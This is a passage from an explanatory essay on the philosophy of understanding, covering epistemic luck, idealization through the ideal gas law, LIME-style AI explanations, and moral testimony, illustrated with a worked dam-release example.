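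Suppose a ranger thinks lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line may have started a forest fire, and has an explanation for each. She can join these into one either-or explanation that is bound to cover the real cause. Wei sensibly gives the joined explanation a lower grade than the separate ones, because it no longer picks out what happened. But Wei leaves whoever applies the logic to decide what makes one standard more demanding than another. Someone could use the logic to record that the mechanic understands engines better than the driver, but not to find this out.

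*A Theory of Understanding* (2026) is about what a mind can come to understand at all. It represents a mind as a set of starting concepts and a set of rules for reaching new ones. In one example, two people start with counting. One learns addition and then spatial arrays, such as rows of dots, while the other learns arrays first and then addition. Both can then reach multiplication. Everything a mind can reach in this way is its "understanding horizon". This fits the fact that the line about saturated ground is enough for one official and useless to another, who starts with different concepts. But a concept is either within the horizon or outside it, so the model can't represent the difference between a good mechanic and a mediocre one.

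Computer scientists have often measured understanding by compression, meaning how briefly one can describe some data. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin declared that "comprehension is compression". Johannes Kepler, for instance, reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann think understanding and compression are closely linked but not identical. A stenographer could have greatly shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it out in shorthand, without understanding the planets any better than Brahe did.

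They hold that a person who understands something has a mental model of how its parts are related. The model lets her predict, and she need not store separately whatever she can predict. If L stands for the length of a description, M for the model and D for the data, the model compresses the data when

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of what one must still add to it. Suppose someone has to report, for each hour of the day, whether it rained. Without a model, she sends 24 symbols. If she and the recipient both know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, she can send the hour when the rain began and any exceptions. Compression and understanding so often go together because compression is, in Queloz and Beckmann's phrase, the "shadow" of understanding.

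Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people care whether others understand. Nobody can watch a doctor or a pilot handle every unusual situation in advance, so people ask her to explain a principle or answer a what-if question. This is quicker than compiling a record of her past work, and safer than asking her whether she understands, since people often overrate their own grasp. Queloz and Beckmann think that humans favour short, general principles partly because they have to show their understanding to others and teach it. An AI system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either. They expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. If the forecasting system above the dam is like that, the official cannot adopt its model and will need a much shorter one of her own.

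### The reservoir in numbers

A short model of the lake is available. As long as the flows stay steady,

level rise = (inflow − release) × time ÷ surface area

Suppose the official has to approve the release for the ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, in which most of the storm's water will reach the lake. The lake covers 10 square kilometres and has 2.0 metres of freeboard, the height between the water and the top of the dam. The system forecasts an inflow of 600 cubic metres per second and recommends a release of 200.

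If the gates stay shut, 21.6 million cubic metres of water will spread over 10 million square metres of lake. The level will rise by 2.16 metres and water will go over the top of the dam. With the recommended release, the level will rise by 1.44 metres.

A tributary joins the river below the dam, just above a village that floods when the river there carries more than 250 cubic metres per second. The tributary is carrying 40, so the release will bring the total to 240. Shortly before the gates are due to open, someone in the village phones to say that the tributary is now carrying 80.

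| Release (m³/s) | Tributary (m³/s) | Rise of the lake (m) | River at the village (m³/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.16 | 40 | Water goes over the dam |
| 200 | 40 | 1.44 | 240 | Dam and village both safe |
| 200 | 80 | 1.44 | 280 | Village floods |
| 170 | 80 | 1.55 | 250 | Dam and village both safe |

An official who knows only that 200 is the best release can't tell from the recommendation that this stopped being true when the tributary rose. If the phone call worries her, she can send the question back and hope for an answer in time. If she refuses the release altogether, she saves the village from this flood, but the lake goes over the dam.

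An official who grasps how the levels depend on the flows can see that the release must fall by 30, to 170. She can also check that the lake has room for the water she is holding back, since it will now rise by 1.55 metres, which leaves 0.45. If another caller reports heavy rain in a valley that drains into a different river, she knows she can ignore the report.

She could have caught some mistakes before anyone phoned. If a typing error had turned the 200 into 20, she would have worked out a rise of 2.09 metres and refused to sign. She might also ask why the system chose 200 when a release of 100 would keep the rise to 1.80 metres. There may be a good reason, such as a wider margin for error. But if the storm misses and nothing flows in, ten hours at 200 will lower the lake by 0.72 metres, twice as much as at 100, and the farmers may want that water in August.

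The other official would have known to stop if the recommendation had included the words "safe while the tributary stays below 50", and people who design such recommendations should probably include lines like it. A reductionist could therefore say that she merely needed to know more. But that line would not have told her to release 170. The official with the formula can do without a table, which would need 30,000 rows to cover fifty inflows, twenty-five releases and every whole number of hours up to twenty-four, even before adding the tributary.

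She needs to know the limits of her own model. The formula assumes steady flows. If all the storm's water arrived in the first five hours, the lake would still be 1.44 metres higher after ten hours, but it would have risen by 1.80 metres along the way. She also has to trust the forecast of 600, because it comes from weather models and river measurements that she can't work through herself. If the true inflow were 800, the recommended release of 200 would let the lake rise by 2.16 metres, the same as keeping the gates shut in the storm she expected.

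## The history book that came out true: understanding by luck

Suppose the forecast of 600 cubic metres per second is right only by accident, because the forecaster misread an instrument. The official then does not know how much water is coming, for much the same reason that Smith did not know about the coins. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still understand why the lake will overflow if the gates stay shut.

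### The reader and the Comanches

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks understanding can survive this kind of luck. He first argued for this in 2003, using the example of a reader who learns from a textbook why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Her textbook is accurate, but most others on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those.

Kvanvig (2009), in *The Value of Understanding*, made the luck much more extreme. This time the reader's own book is full of errors, but she is dyslexic and her misreadings happen to correct them. If the book wrongly dates a raid to 1760, say, she reads 1706, which is right. She ends up with a wholly accurate account and sees how its parts fit together. Kvanvig's argument that she understands without knowing goes roughly like this:

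1. To know a body of information, a person must know the truths that make it up.
2. A person knows something only if it is no accident that she is right about it.
3. To understand a subject, a person needs true beliefs about it that are reasonable given her evidence, and a grasp of how they are connected. It can be an accident that the beliefs are true.
4. The reader has such beliefs and such a grasp, but only by accident. So she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains, and does not know it.

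Nearly all the disagreement is about step 3. Kvanvig supports it by pointing out that the reader can correctly answer any question about the subject. He also thinks that when we ask whether someone knows, we consider her evidence and whether she was right by chance, but when we ask whether she understands, we consider how well she sees the connections.

Kvanvig adds that we might well call the reader lucky to understand the Comanches, but should not call her lucky to know about them, because knowledge rules out that kind of luck. This last point is weak, because a passenger who happens to overhear that her train is cancelled does know it, and is lucky to know it. Some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge, so Kvanvig needs a case in which luck prevents knowledge but not understanding.

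### Albert's vase and Becky's chestnut

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues there are no such cases. In one example, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking off a vase, and by coincidence his dog is doing exactly that in front of him. He identifies the right cause and sees how it led to the effect, which seems to be all Kvanvig asks for. Yet Grimm thinks Albert does not understand why the vase fell, since he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat or a squirrel.

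Grimm also imagines a blacksmith who heats his anvil until the chestnuts on it explode, timing his hammer to graze each one at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters a chestnut. Becky, who is watching, concludes that the hammer did it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

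Grimm then returns to the Comanches and distinguishes the case where the reader's own source is bad from the case where the other sources within her reach are bad. Suppose her own source is bad because a lazy author made up the whole book, but every claim in it happens to be true. Grimm allows that she achieves something by piecing together an explanation from it, but he thinks she needs a firmer connection to the real Comanches to understand why they dominated the plains.

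If the reader's source is good and only the others are bad, Grimm is willing to say that she understands, but then he thinks she also knows. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives the right answer, Vienna. Asked which child knows the capital, people tend to pick the one who read that book. If that child had already believed the falsehoods in twenty other books, we would be less inclined to say that he knew, and Grimm thinks the same would go for a reader's understanding. His argument requires only that luck rule out understanding in the same cases where it rules out knowledge, not that it always do so.

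Kvanvig gave his answer in response to a similar case from DePaul and Grimm. A reporter makes up an account of a World Cup match in which the United States beat Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud. By chance, the account is true. DePaul and Grimm say that someone who believes the report does not understand why the winning goal was scored. Kvanvig says that she does, but that she doesn't understand how she came by that understanding. He would say the same about Richard Foley's example of Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a man who can answer questions on any subject. Kvanvig thinks Swampman understands all these subjects without having knowledge of any of them, and cannot understand how he came to be so well informed.

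This distinction is useful, but it does not show that Kvanvig is right about the match. He admits that his theory influences his reactions to such cases, and he rightly complains that DePaul and Grimm offer little more than their own reactions in response.

### Two kinds of luck

Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills take a position in between, which depends on the kind of luck involved. With Gettier luck, something goes wrong between the person and the fact, and chance puts it right. James, who took a robot for a dog while a real dog lay hidden nearby, is an example. With environmental luck, nothing goes wrong, but it easily could have. The standard example is a driver who looks at a real barn and believes it is one, in a district where nearly all the other "barns" are painted fronts she couldn't have told apart from it.

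Pritchard and Hills think that both kinds of luck rule out knowledge but only Gettier luck rules out understanding. Pritchard's main example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is again a house fire. The owner asks a fire officer what caused it and gets the correct explanation, but everyone else at the scene is wearing a fire officer costume and would have told her something false. Pritchard thinks she now understands why her house burned down, because she consulted a real expert and took in what he said. He thinks she does not know why, because she could easily have asked someone else. If she had asked one of the people in costume and he had happened to guess right, she would neither know nor understand why it burned down.

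On this view, Kvanvig's two versions of the Comanche case come out differently:

| Case | Kind of luck | Kvanvig | Pritchard and Hills | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate book among bad ones | Environmental | Understands, doesn't know | Understands, doesn't know | Usually both; neither if the luck is glaring |
| Bad book that the reader misreads into truth | Gettier | Understands, doesn't know | Neither | Neither |

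The middle position fits the idea that a person achieves understanding through her own abilities. The owner used her abilities properly, and the people in costume did not interfere. But the position separates understanding from knowledge only if she does not know why her house burned down, and Hawthorne's example of the children makes this doubtful. If the child with the right book knows the capital of Austria, it is hard to see why the owner who found the right officer does not know the cause of the fire.

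Other philosophers have argued that understanding can survive more luck than this, or less. Rohwer argues that it can survive even Gettier luck if it draws on several sources, some good and some bad, and that the fake officer seems so damaging only because he is the sole source. Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, sides with Grimm, arguing that understanding requires a reliable way of evaluating explanations. This requirement would explain why the dyslexic reader fails to understand, since misreading is not a reliable way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Its implications for environmental luck are less clear, because a person can use a reliable ability in a place where it would usually fail, as the driver does among the false barns.

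### Bad news about the source

Dellsén and Hills have another argument for separating understanding from knowledge, which doesn't depend on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dellsén's example of someone who correctly learns how a car engine works, then gets misleading evidence that her teacher is unreliable. Many epistemologists would say that she no longer knows how the engine works, because she has good reason to doubt what she was told. Dellsén thinks that she still understands it, because her grasp of how it works is still correct.

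This is plausible if we imagine her working on the engine. She can still predict what a stuck thermostat will do, even after the bad news about her teacher. But it matters how she reacts. If she stops believing the account, she can still reason with it, as a historian of science can reason with the phlogiston theory, but she no longer takes it to describe her engine. If she ignores the evidence and goes on believing the account, she may keep her understanding, but she is being unreasonable. Dellsén's example is therefore most convincing when the person can test the account and see that it works, which also gives her new evidence that it is true.

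### What people say about lucky cases

Because the debate depends so much on reactions to invented stories, some researchers have studied how people with no stake in it react. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, gave 154 adults in the United States one of four versions of the chestnut story. In the ordinary version, the hammer breaks the chestnut, as it usually does. In the lucky version, the heat usually breaks it, but this time the hammer does. In the third, Becky has eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her visions happen to match what is going on. In the fourth, she is wrong. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed either that Becky "knows" why the chestnut exploded or that she "understands" why.

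The lucky version did not significantly lower either rating. The hallucination lowered both to about the middle of the scale, and the false belief lowered both almost to the bottom. Ratings of knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly in any of the four versions. They also remained similar when 46 new participants rated both knowledge and understanding, and when another 80 read about either Swampman or a man who had learned his science in the usual way.

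These results don't fit anyone's view well, except perhaps Grimm's. He was wrong about how most people would judge Becky, but right that their judgements of knowledge and understanding would rise and fall together. The researchers excluded 132 other people from the first experiment for failing questions about the story, though including them didn't change the pattern. A more serious limitation is that samples of this size could miss a small difference. In a later experiment, on knowledge of a whole subject, there was some evidence that people were readier to grant lucky knowledge than lucky understanding, which is the reverse of the gap Kvanvig proposed.

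In an earlier study, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2016) found that people are more reluctant to say "understands" than "knows" when a person has very little explanatory information. This reluctance was related to how willing they were to defer to that person as an expert. People seem to distinguish understanding from knowledge by how much a person can explain, not by how she came to be right.

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, wanted to know whether philosophers judge differently. They recruited 582 people, some of them through philosophy blogs, and analysed the answers of 448. Each participant read one of eight stories, four of which were about understanding why. In one, a scientist called Kate tests what caused a chemical reaction. Someone has tampered with every instrument on her table but one, and by luck she picks the good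 one. In the matching story without luck, all the instruments work. The table gives average agreement, out of seven, for the four stories about understanding:

| Participants | Understands: no luck | Understands: luck | Knows: no luck | Knows: luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree in philosophy | 5.60 | 5.58 | 5.88 | 5.67 |
| Master's or PhD in philosophy | 5.24 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 4.73 |
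| Self-rated high expertise in epistemology | 5.85 | 4.64 | 5.38 | 3.55 |

Luck hardly affected the ratings given by people without a graduate degree in philosophy. Those with one gave lower ratings for knowledge when luck was involved, but not for understanding, as Pritchard would predict. Carter and colleagues see this as support for the view that understanding is not a kind of knowledge, which two of them had already defended in print. However, the effect of luck on knowledge ratings in these stories did not differ significantly between people with and without such degrees. The self-rated experts in epistemology gave Kate and her counterpart lower ratings for both knowledge and understanding. There were only 24 of these experts, too few for a firm conclusion, but their ratings hardly support the idea that expertise reveals a difference between the two.

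Kvanvig could fairly reply that he is interested in understanding itself, not in how people use the word. He would then need another reason to call the dyslexic reader's state understanding, and the best one available is what she can do with it.

### A correct explanation from a bad adviser

Suppose the official at the dam gets her explanations from an old program that is wrong nine times out of ten, and she doesn't know this. Tonight it happens to be right about the inflow, the release and the reason for the release. She follows the explanation, works through the formula, and cuts the release to 170 when the tributary rises. Kvanvig would say she understands why the release is best, but Grimm and Pritchard would disagree because her source is unreliable.

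Whichever of them is right, she has approved the release and not merely assented to it. The decision is her own, and she can give her grounds for it. But she might not have refused if the explanation had been false. Over ten storms, the program will give her nine bad explanations and one good one. Her grasp of the lake will help her catch some of the bad ones, but even if she catches six, she will sign three bad recommendations along with the good one. The town has good reason to want a different adviser, even though tonight's decision was correct and she did nothing careless.

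Her grasp protects her better against some errors than others. She can test the formula against records of past storms, and once she has, it no longer matters that she got it from a bad program. But she can't test the forecast this way until the storm has arrived.

Suppose a colleague shows her the program's record just before she signs. If Dellsén is right, she still understands why the release is best, because the explanation is correct and she can reason with it. But she would be reckless to open the gates on that basis, so she needs more than understanding. She should get a second forecast from a source with a better record. If that forecast is also 600, she can approve the same release for the same reason, and she will no longer be right by accident.

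## The ideal gas law: whether understanding must be true

Even with a reliable forecast, the official at the dam reasons with a formula that assumes steady flows, which real storms don't produce. Scientists often put false assumptions like this in models and explanations on purpose. These are called idealizations, and much of physics, biology and economics relies on them. If people can understand things through explanations they know to be partly false, then understanding is not factive, meaning that it doesn't require truth as knowledge does. According to Doyle, Egan and colleagues in *Non-Factive Understanding*, the ideal gas law is arguably the central example in the dispute over whether understanding is factive.

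### Molecules that ignore one another

The law relates four measurable properties of a gas in a container:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), T the temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. If the volume halves at a fixed temperature, the pressure doubles.

The law itself contains no reference to molecules, a point Doyle and colleagues stress because philosophers often call the law false on the ground that real molecules are nothing like ideal ones. The falsehoods are in the assumptions from which physicists derive it. According to Jones in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, the law is exactly true of a gas that meets those assumptions, one made of points that move at random, do not interact, and lose no energy in collisions.

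The derivation starts by adding up all the states the gas could be in, weighted by their probability. Call the total Z. If the molecules ignore one another, each has the whole container to itself, so the number of states open to it is proportional to V. For N molecules these numbers multiply, which makes Z proportional to V^N. The pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of Z grows with volume:

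P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

Here k is another constant, and Nk equals nR, so this is the gas law. If the molecules attract one another, the states available to each depend on where all the others are, and the simple multiplication no longer works. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption that molecules do not interact is inconsistent with the rest of the derivation, since a gas needs some interaction to settle at a definite temperature and pressure.

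### How wrong the law is

In 1873 Johannes van der Waals published a more accurate equation. For one mole of gas it is:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b accounts for the space molecules take up, and a accounts for their attraction to one another. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 litres, and a is about 3.59 when volume is in litres and pressure is in atmospheres. At 300 K, or 27 °C, RT is 24.6 in the same units.

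In a one-litre flask, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. Van der Waals's equation corrects for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure to 25.7 atmospheres, and for their attraction, which lowers it by 3.6, to 22.1. In a 24.6-litre container, these corrections are about 0.002 and 0.006 atmospheres, too small for almost any gauge to show.

| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals (atm) | Ideal law too high by |
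|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.001 | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.92 | 4.82 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 49.2 | 39.5 | 25% |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, but a closer one. The ideal gas law is nearly right about thin gases and badly wrong about dense ones, although its assumptions about molecules are equally false of both.

### Useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin holds that such "felicitous falsehoods" can give understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with a paint sample in a hardware store. The sample may differ slightly from the paint in the tin, but it still shows a customer what jonquil yellow looks like. Elgin calls this exemplification. An imaginary gas of points that do not interact likewise shows a pattern found in real gases, that pressure rises as volume shrinks.

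Carbon dioxide in the large container matches this sample to within half a percent. The match is poor in the flask. The ideal gas law implies that halving the volume from one litre doubles the pressure, but by van der Waals's equation the pressure rises by only 78%. Anyone who learns from the sample therefore needs to know where it matches. Elgin accepts that it may match in only a minority of cases. Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material to another, is accurate only for materials whose properties are the same in every direction. Most materials are not like that, but scientists particularly care about those that are. A critic could still reply that the customer learns from what the sample and the paint have in common, and learns nothing from the slight difference in shade.

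On Michael Strevens's view, a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero is marking them as irrelevant to what she wants to explain, which is usually something broad, such as why pressure times volume stays roughly constant. *Idealisations in Economics* explains the reasoning. Some influences affect a quantity's exact value but not its rough value, and an explanation of the rough value is better without them. In the large container, attraction lowers a pressure of about 1 atmosphere by only 0.006 atmospheres, so it is correct to mark it as irrelevant. In the flask, attraction lowers the pressure by 3.6 atmospheres, so setting it to zero would mislead. If Strevens is right, a person can grasp a truth about which factors matter, but she has to recognize that the zero marks the forces as irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a scientist who took the ideal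 gas law as plain fact would have a defective understanding of gases.

Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, goes further and argues that idealizations help people understand because they are false. Almost everything has more causes than a human mind can follow, so to see one pattern clearly, scientists have to misrepresent the rest. She points out that they still use the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available, which would be strange if they were only after truth. The carbon dioxide figures support her. Van der Waals's equation needs a separate a and b for each gas, which obscures the fact that a mole of helium and a mole of carbon dioxide exert almost the same pressure in a large container.

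Her view also covers falsehoods about things that do make a difference. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells one of her examples. Vampire bats feed other bats that found no blood that night. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction and chance do affect how traits spread, and the modellers leave them out because those effects would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

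Potochnik admits that someone could still insist that understanding must be true by saying that the gas law is true of the pattern, if not of the gas. She answers that scientists are trying to explain the gas, and no real gas consists of point particles that don't interact. This part of the dispute is almost entirely about words, since both sides agree about how gases behave and what a physicist can do with the law.

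### Only a convenience?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the falsehoods are merely convenient, and that anything in an idealization that contributes to understanding is approximately true. They begin by granting that the assumption of non-interacting molecules makes the calculation easier and some features more noticeable. They then show that physicists can reach the same result without it, from a longer equation called the virial expansion:

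PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C between triplets, and so on. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, van der Waals's constants give a B of about −0.10 litres, so the B term lowers the pressure by about 10% at a volume of one litre and by 0.4% at 24.6 litres. As the volume grows, all the extra terms shrink towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false assumption works only because these terms vanish. If they didn't, physicists who relied on the assumption would have dismissed forces that matter.

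They also argue that helping someone reach a truth is not enough to give a falsehood this kind of value. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence helps these people, but it would be odd to say that it offers any insight into gases.

Doyle and colleagues defend the opposite view. Their test requires that a false claim provide some understanding, as Copernicus's circular orbits did before Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and that replacing it with a more accurate claim not improve that understanding. They think the ideal gas law meets both conditions. The virial expansion shows more clearly why the forces don't matter, but the short derivation shows more clearly that they don't, and it is much easier to follow. They add that physicists introduce another falsehood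 when they derive the gas law from the expansion, because they let the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity. This last point seems weak if an approximate result will do, because a volume of 24.6 litres already brings the correction below 1%.

Their example of liquid helium is harder to dismiss. Physicists who treat it as a gas of non-interacting particles, which is far from true, predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K. It does become a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. Sullivan and Khalifa could reply that the model accurately represents helium atoms as identical quantum particles, and that the prediction depends on this. Khalifa, who co-wrote both papers, now rejects an assumption he made in the one with Doyle, that easier calculation and greater salience have epistemic value because they help people towards understanding.

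Sullivan and Khalifa's position allows that a person may get no understanding from a model she can't follow, and that the idealized model may be the only one she can follow. They treat this as a fact about how readable models are. How philosophers classify the benefit hardly matters to someone who has to approve an action by a deadline. If she can't follow the accurate model, a simplified one may be her only way to understand anything about the decision.

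### Which claims are central

Kvanvig thinks a person can understand a subject while having some false beliefs about it, provided that her central beliefs are true. This fits how people talk about experts, who can be wrong about a minor detail and still understand their field.

Whether the ideal gas law is wrong about something central depends on the question. If a student wants to know why a mole of carbon dioxide in 24.6 litres has a pressure of about one atmosphere, the attraction between molecules, which the law ignores, is a side issue. But if someone squeezes the gas into a tenth of a litre at 300 K, part of it turns to liquid. Attraction is central to explaining this, and an ideal gas never liquefies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what makes a belief central is one of the questions that views like Kvanvig's have yet to answer.

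Elgin's example of a second grader is also a problem for the view that the central beliefs in someone's understanding must be true. The child thinks that humans descended from apes, but humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Her false belief is central to her idea of evolution, yet she seems to understand something. Pritchard suggests that scientists can accept the gas law as a premise without believing that any gas fits it exactly, so they need not have any false beliefs. That doesn't help with the child, who believes what she says. A person with a simplified briefing could be in either position, depending on whether anyone has told her that it is simplified.

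### Explaining an AI system with a simpler one

Software now produces some of these briefings. Many AI systems that assess loan applications or label images have learned from examples, and they compute functions too complicated for anyone to follow, including their developers. One remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Fleisher defends this practice, and his main example is a method called LIME. To explain why a system refused a loan, LIME works roughly like this:

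1. It makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher salary, say, or less debt.
2. It runs each copy through the original system and records the answer.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to these answers, giving most importance to the copies that are most like the real application.
4. It reports which features have the largest weights.

One system was good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Using LIME, its developers found that the system was relying on the snow in the background.

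Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call such explanations "fool's gold". The simple model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers, so they think it supplies a rationalization and makes people think they understand when they don't. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because both are also true of the ideal gas law. A person can follow LIME's sum, as a student can follow PV = nRT. LIME sets unimportant features to zero, as physicists do with the forces between molecules. It also considers only small changes to the application, so it leaves out factors that would matter if the applicant's circumstances were very different, much as the bat model leaves out sex.

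The comparison is a good reason to think that explanations of this kind can give understanding, but it does not show that they usually do. Fleisher acknowledges that successful uses may be rare, because different methods often disagree about the same decision and some can be manipulated.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows only that LIME is meant to idealize, not that it succeeds. Physicists can check that the forces they ignore make no difference, and Sullivan proposes similar checks for AI. One is whether the simple model always gives the same answer as the original. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the original only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Another is whether the original system still makes the same decision when the features the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested this,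 but other researchers had produced LIME explanations that hid the feature with the most influence on the decision.

She also observes that the gas law works mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to see where it is false. Few loan officers know that much about machine learning, and they have nothing like the table of volumes above to show them when an explanation stops being reliable. An explanation that is usually right is therefore much harder for them to use safely than the gas law is for a physicist.

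### What a simplified briefing may get wrong

Suppose a safety officer has to approve filling a one-litre flask with a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K. The flask can safely hold 25 atmospheres. Her briefing uses the ideal gas law and puts the pressure at 24.6 atmospheres. A more accurate figure is 22.1, so the briefing is 11% too high, but she would approve the filling on either figure. If the flask could safely hold only 23 atmospheres, the same briefing would lead her to refuse a filling that is within the limit.

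This suggests that a simplified briefing given to someone who approves an action need not be entirely true, but it must not be false about anything that would change the decision. This condition also gives Kvanvig's word "central" a definite meaning for the approver, since a claim is central if correcting it would change her decision.

An officer has to make both corrections together, however. If someone told the officer with the stronger flask only that molecules take up space, she would calculate a pressure of 25.7 atmospheres and refuse. But the attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by more than their volume raises it, so with both corrections she should still approve.

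The London Underground map, which Sullivan uses to explain idealization, can easily meet the condition even though it straightens the tunnels and distorts the distances between stations. Suppose a head teacher will approve a trip from King's Cross to South Kensington only if the children don't have to change trains. The map correctly shows both stations on the Piccadilly line, and the true shape of the tunnels wouldn't affect her decision.

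A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution shows how a simplification can fail. As Sullivan recounts, the health institute RIVM built it in 2021 and, to reduce computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much farther. An official using the model might have to rule on a new motorway and a new dairy farm, each 8 kilometres from a protected heath. In the model, the motorway would add nothing to the heath's pollution, however heavy the traffic, but the farm would add some. She might approve the motorway and refuse the farm, when more accurate figures would have led her to refuse both. The model did attribute too much of the pollution to farms, and the Dutch later dropped the 5-kilometre cut-off.

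A physicist knows that zero force between molecules in an ideal gas is an assumption, but the official could easily take the model's figure of zero pollution from the motorway for a finding. She needs the briefing to state that the model ignores road pollution beyond 5 kilometres, and its writer will know to include this only if they know what she has to decide.

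## The friend who says eating meat is wrong: whether understanding can be passed on

The writer of a briefing can include every relevant fact and still not know whether the official who reads it will understand her own decision. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them things. They have argued about this most over moral questions, where taking someone's word seems odd even to people who do so about train times and the weather.

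### Eleanor and her friend

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who likes meat but has begun to see that there may be something wrong with eating it. She asks a friend whose judgement is usually sound instead of thinking the question through herself. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor takes her word for it. Suppose the friend is right and Eleanor gives up meat.

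Nobody would object if Eleanor had asked her friend whether animals can suffer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls what the friend says "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons, and rejects some simple explanations of why relying on it seems odd. If the problem were that nobody has moral knowledge to pass on, Eleanor ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas most people think she ought to make up her own mind. A shortage of reliable moral judges doesn't explain it either, because that worry applies just as much to Eleanor's own judgement and so gives her no reason to prefer it.

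Hills's own explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which is understanding why a moral claim is true. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. By trusting a reliable friend, Eleanor can come to know that eating meat is wrong.
2. To understand why it is wrong, she would need to grasp the reasons, which takes abilities such as explaining them in her own words and applying them to similar cases.
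3. Her friend's telling her that it is wrong does not give her these abilities.
4. A right act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
5. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said so, and not because of whatever makes eating it wrong. So she does the right thing, but her act lacks moral worth.

Eleanor will notice what she lacks when somebody offers her oysters. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, oysters may be fine, since they probably feel nothing. If it is wrong because farming harms the climate, she might worry more about beef than about chicken. She can't tell which reason applies without phoning her friend again. And if her mother roasts a lamb and asks what is wrong with eating it, Eleanor can only report what her friend said. In the talk *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considered whether someone like Eleanor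 can pass blame, or a request for justification, on to the person she trusted.

The fourth step comes from Kant, who compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first one's act has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is responding to what he was told, not to the customer's claim to her money. Julia Markovits disagrees because she thinks good advice can itself be a right-making reason. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that Markovits then has trouble saying what the doctor has that the patient lacks. That is a fair objection, but Markovits could say that the doctor has more expertise and still give the patient credit for acting well.

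Hills agrees that people with poor judgement may do better to believe what others tell them than to work things out alone. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, goes further. It accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, but denies that this makes relying on it bad or that people would understand more if they ignored it. This seems right about Eleanor, who could believe her friend tonight and think about the reasons tomorrow.

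### If the friend gives a reason

Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong but never tells her why, so her case does not show that moral understanding is more than knowledge. Riaz (2015) holds that to understand why an act is wrong is simply to know that it is wrong because of some further fact. On this view, Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong because she lacks that knowledge.

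A better test is a friend who adds, "because of how much the animals suffer". Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that accepting on someone's word that an action is wrong because it is unjust seems less troubling than accepting only that it is wrong. Riaz would say that Eleanor now understands, while Hills would say that she may still be unable to use the reason, like the boy who knows that faulty wiring burned his house down. But Eleanor already knows a good deal about suffering, whereas the boy knew nothing comparable about wiring, so she can probably work out what to think about eating oysters.

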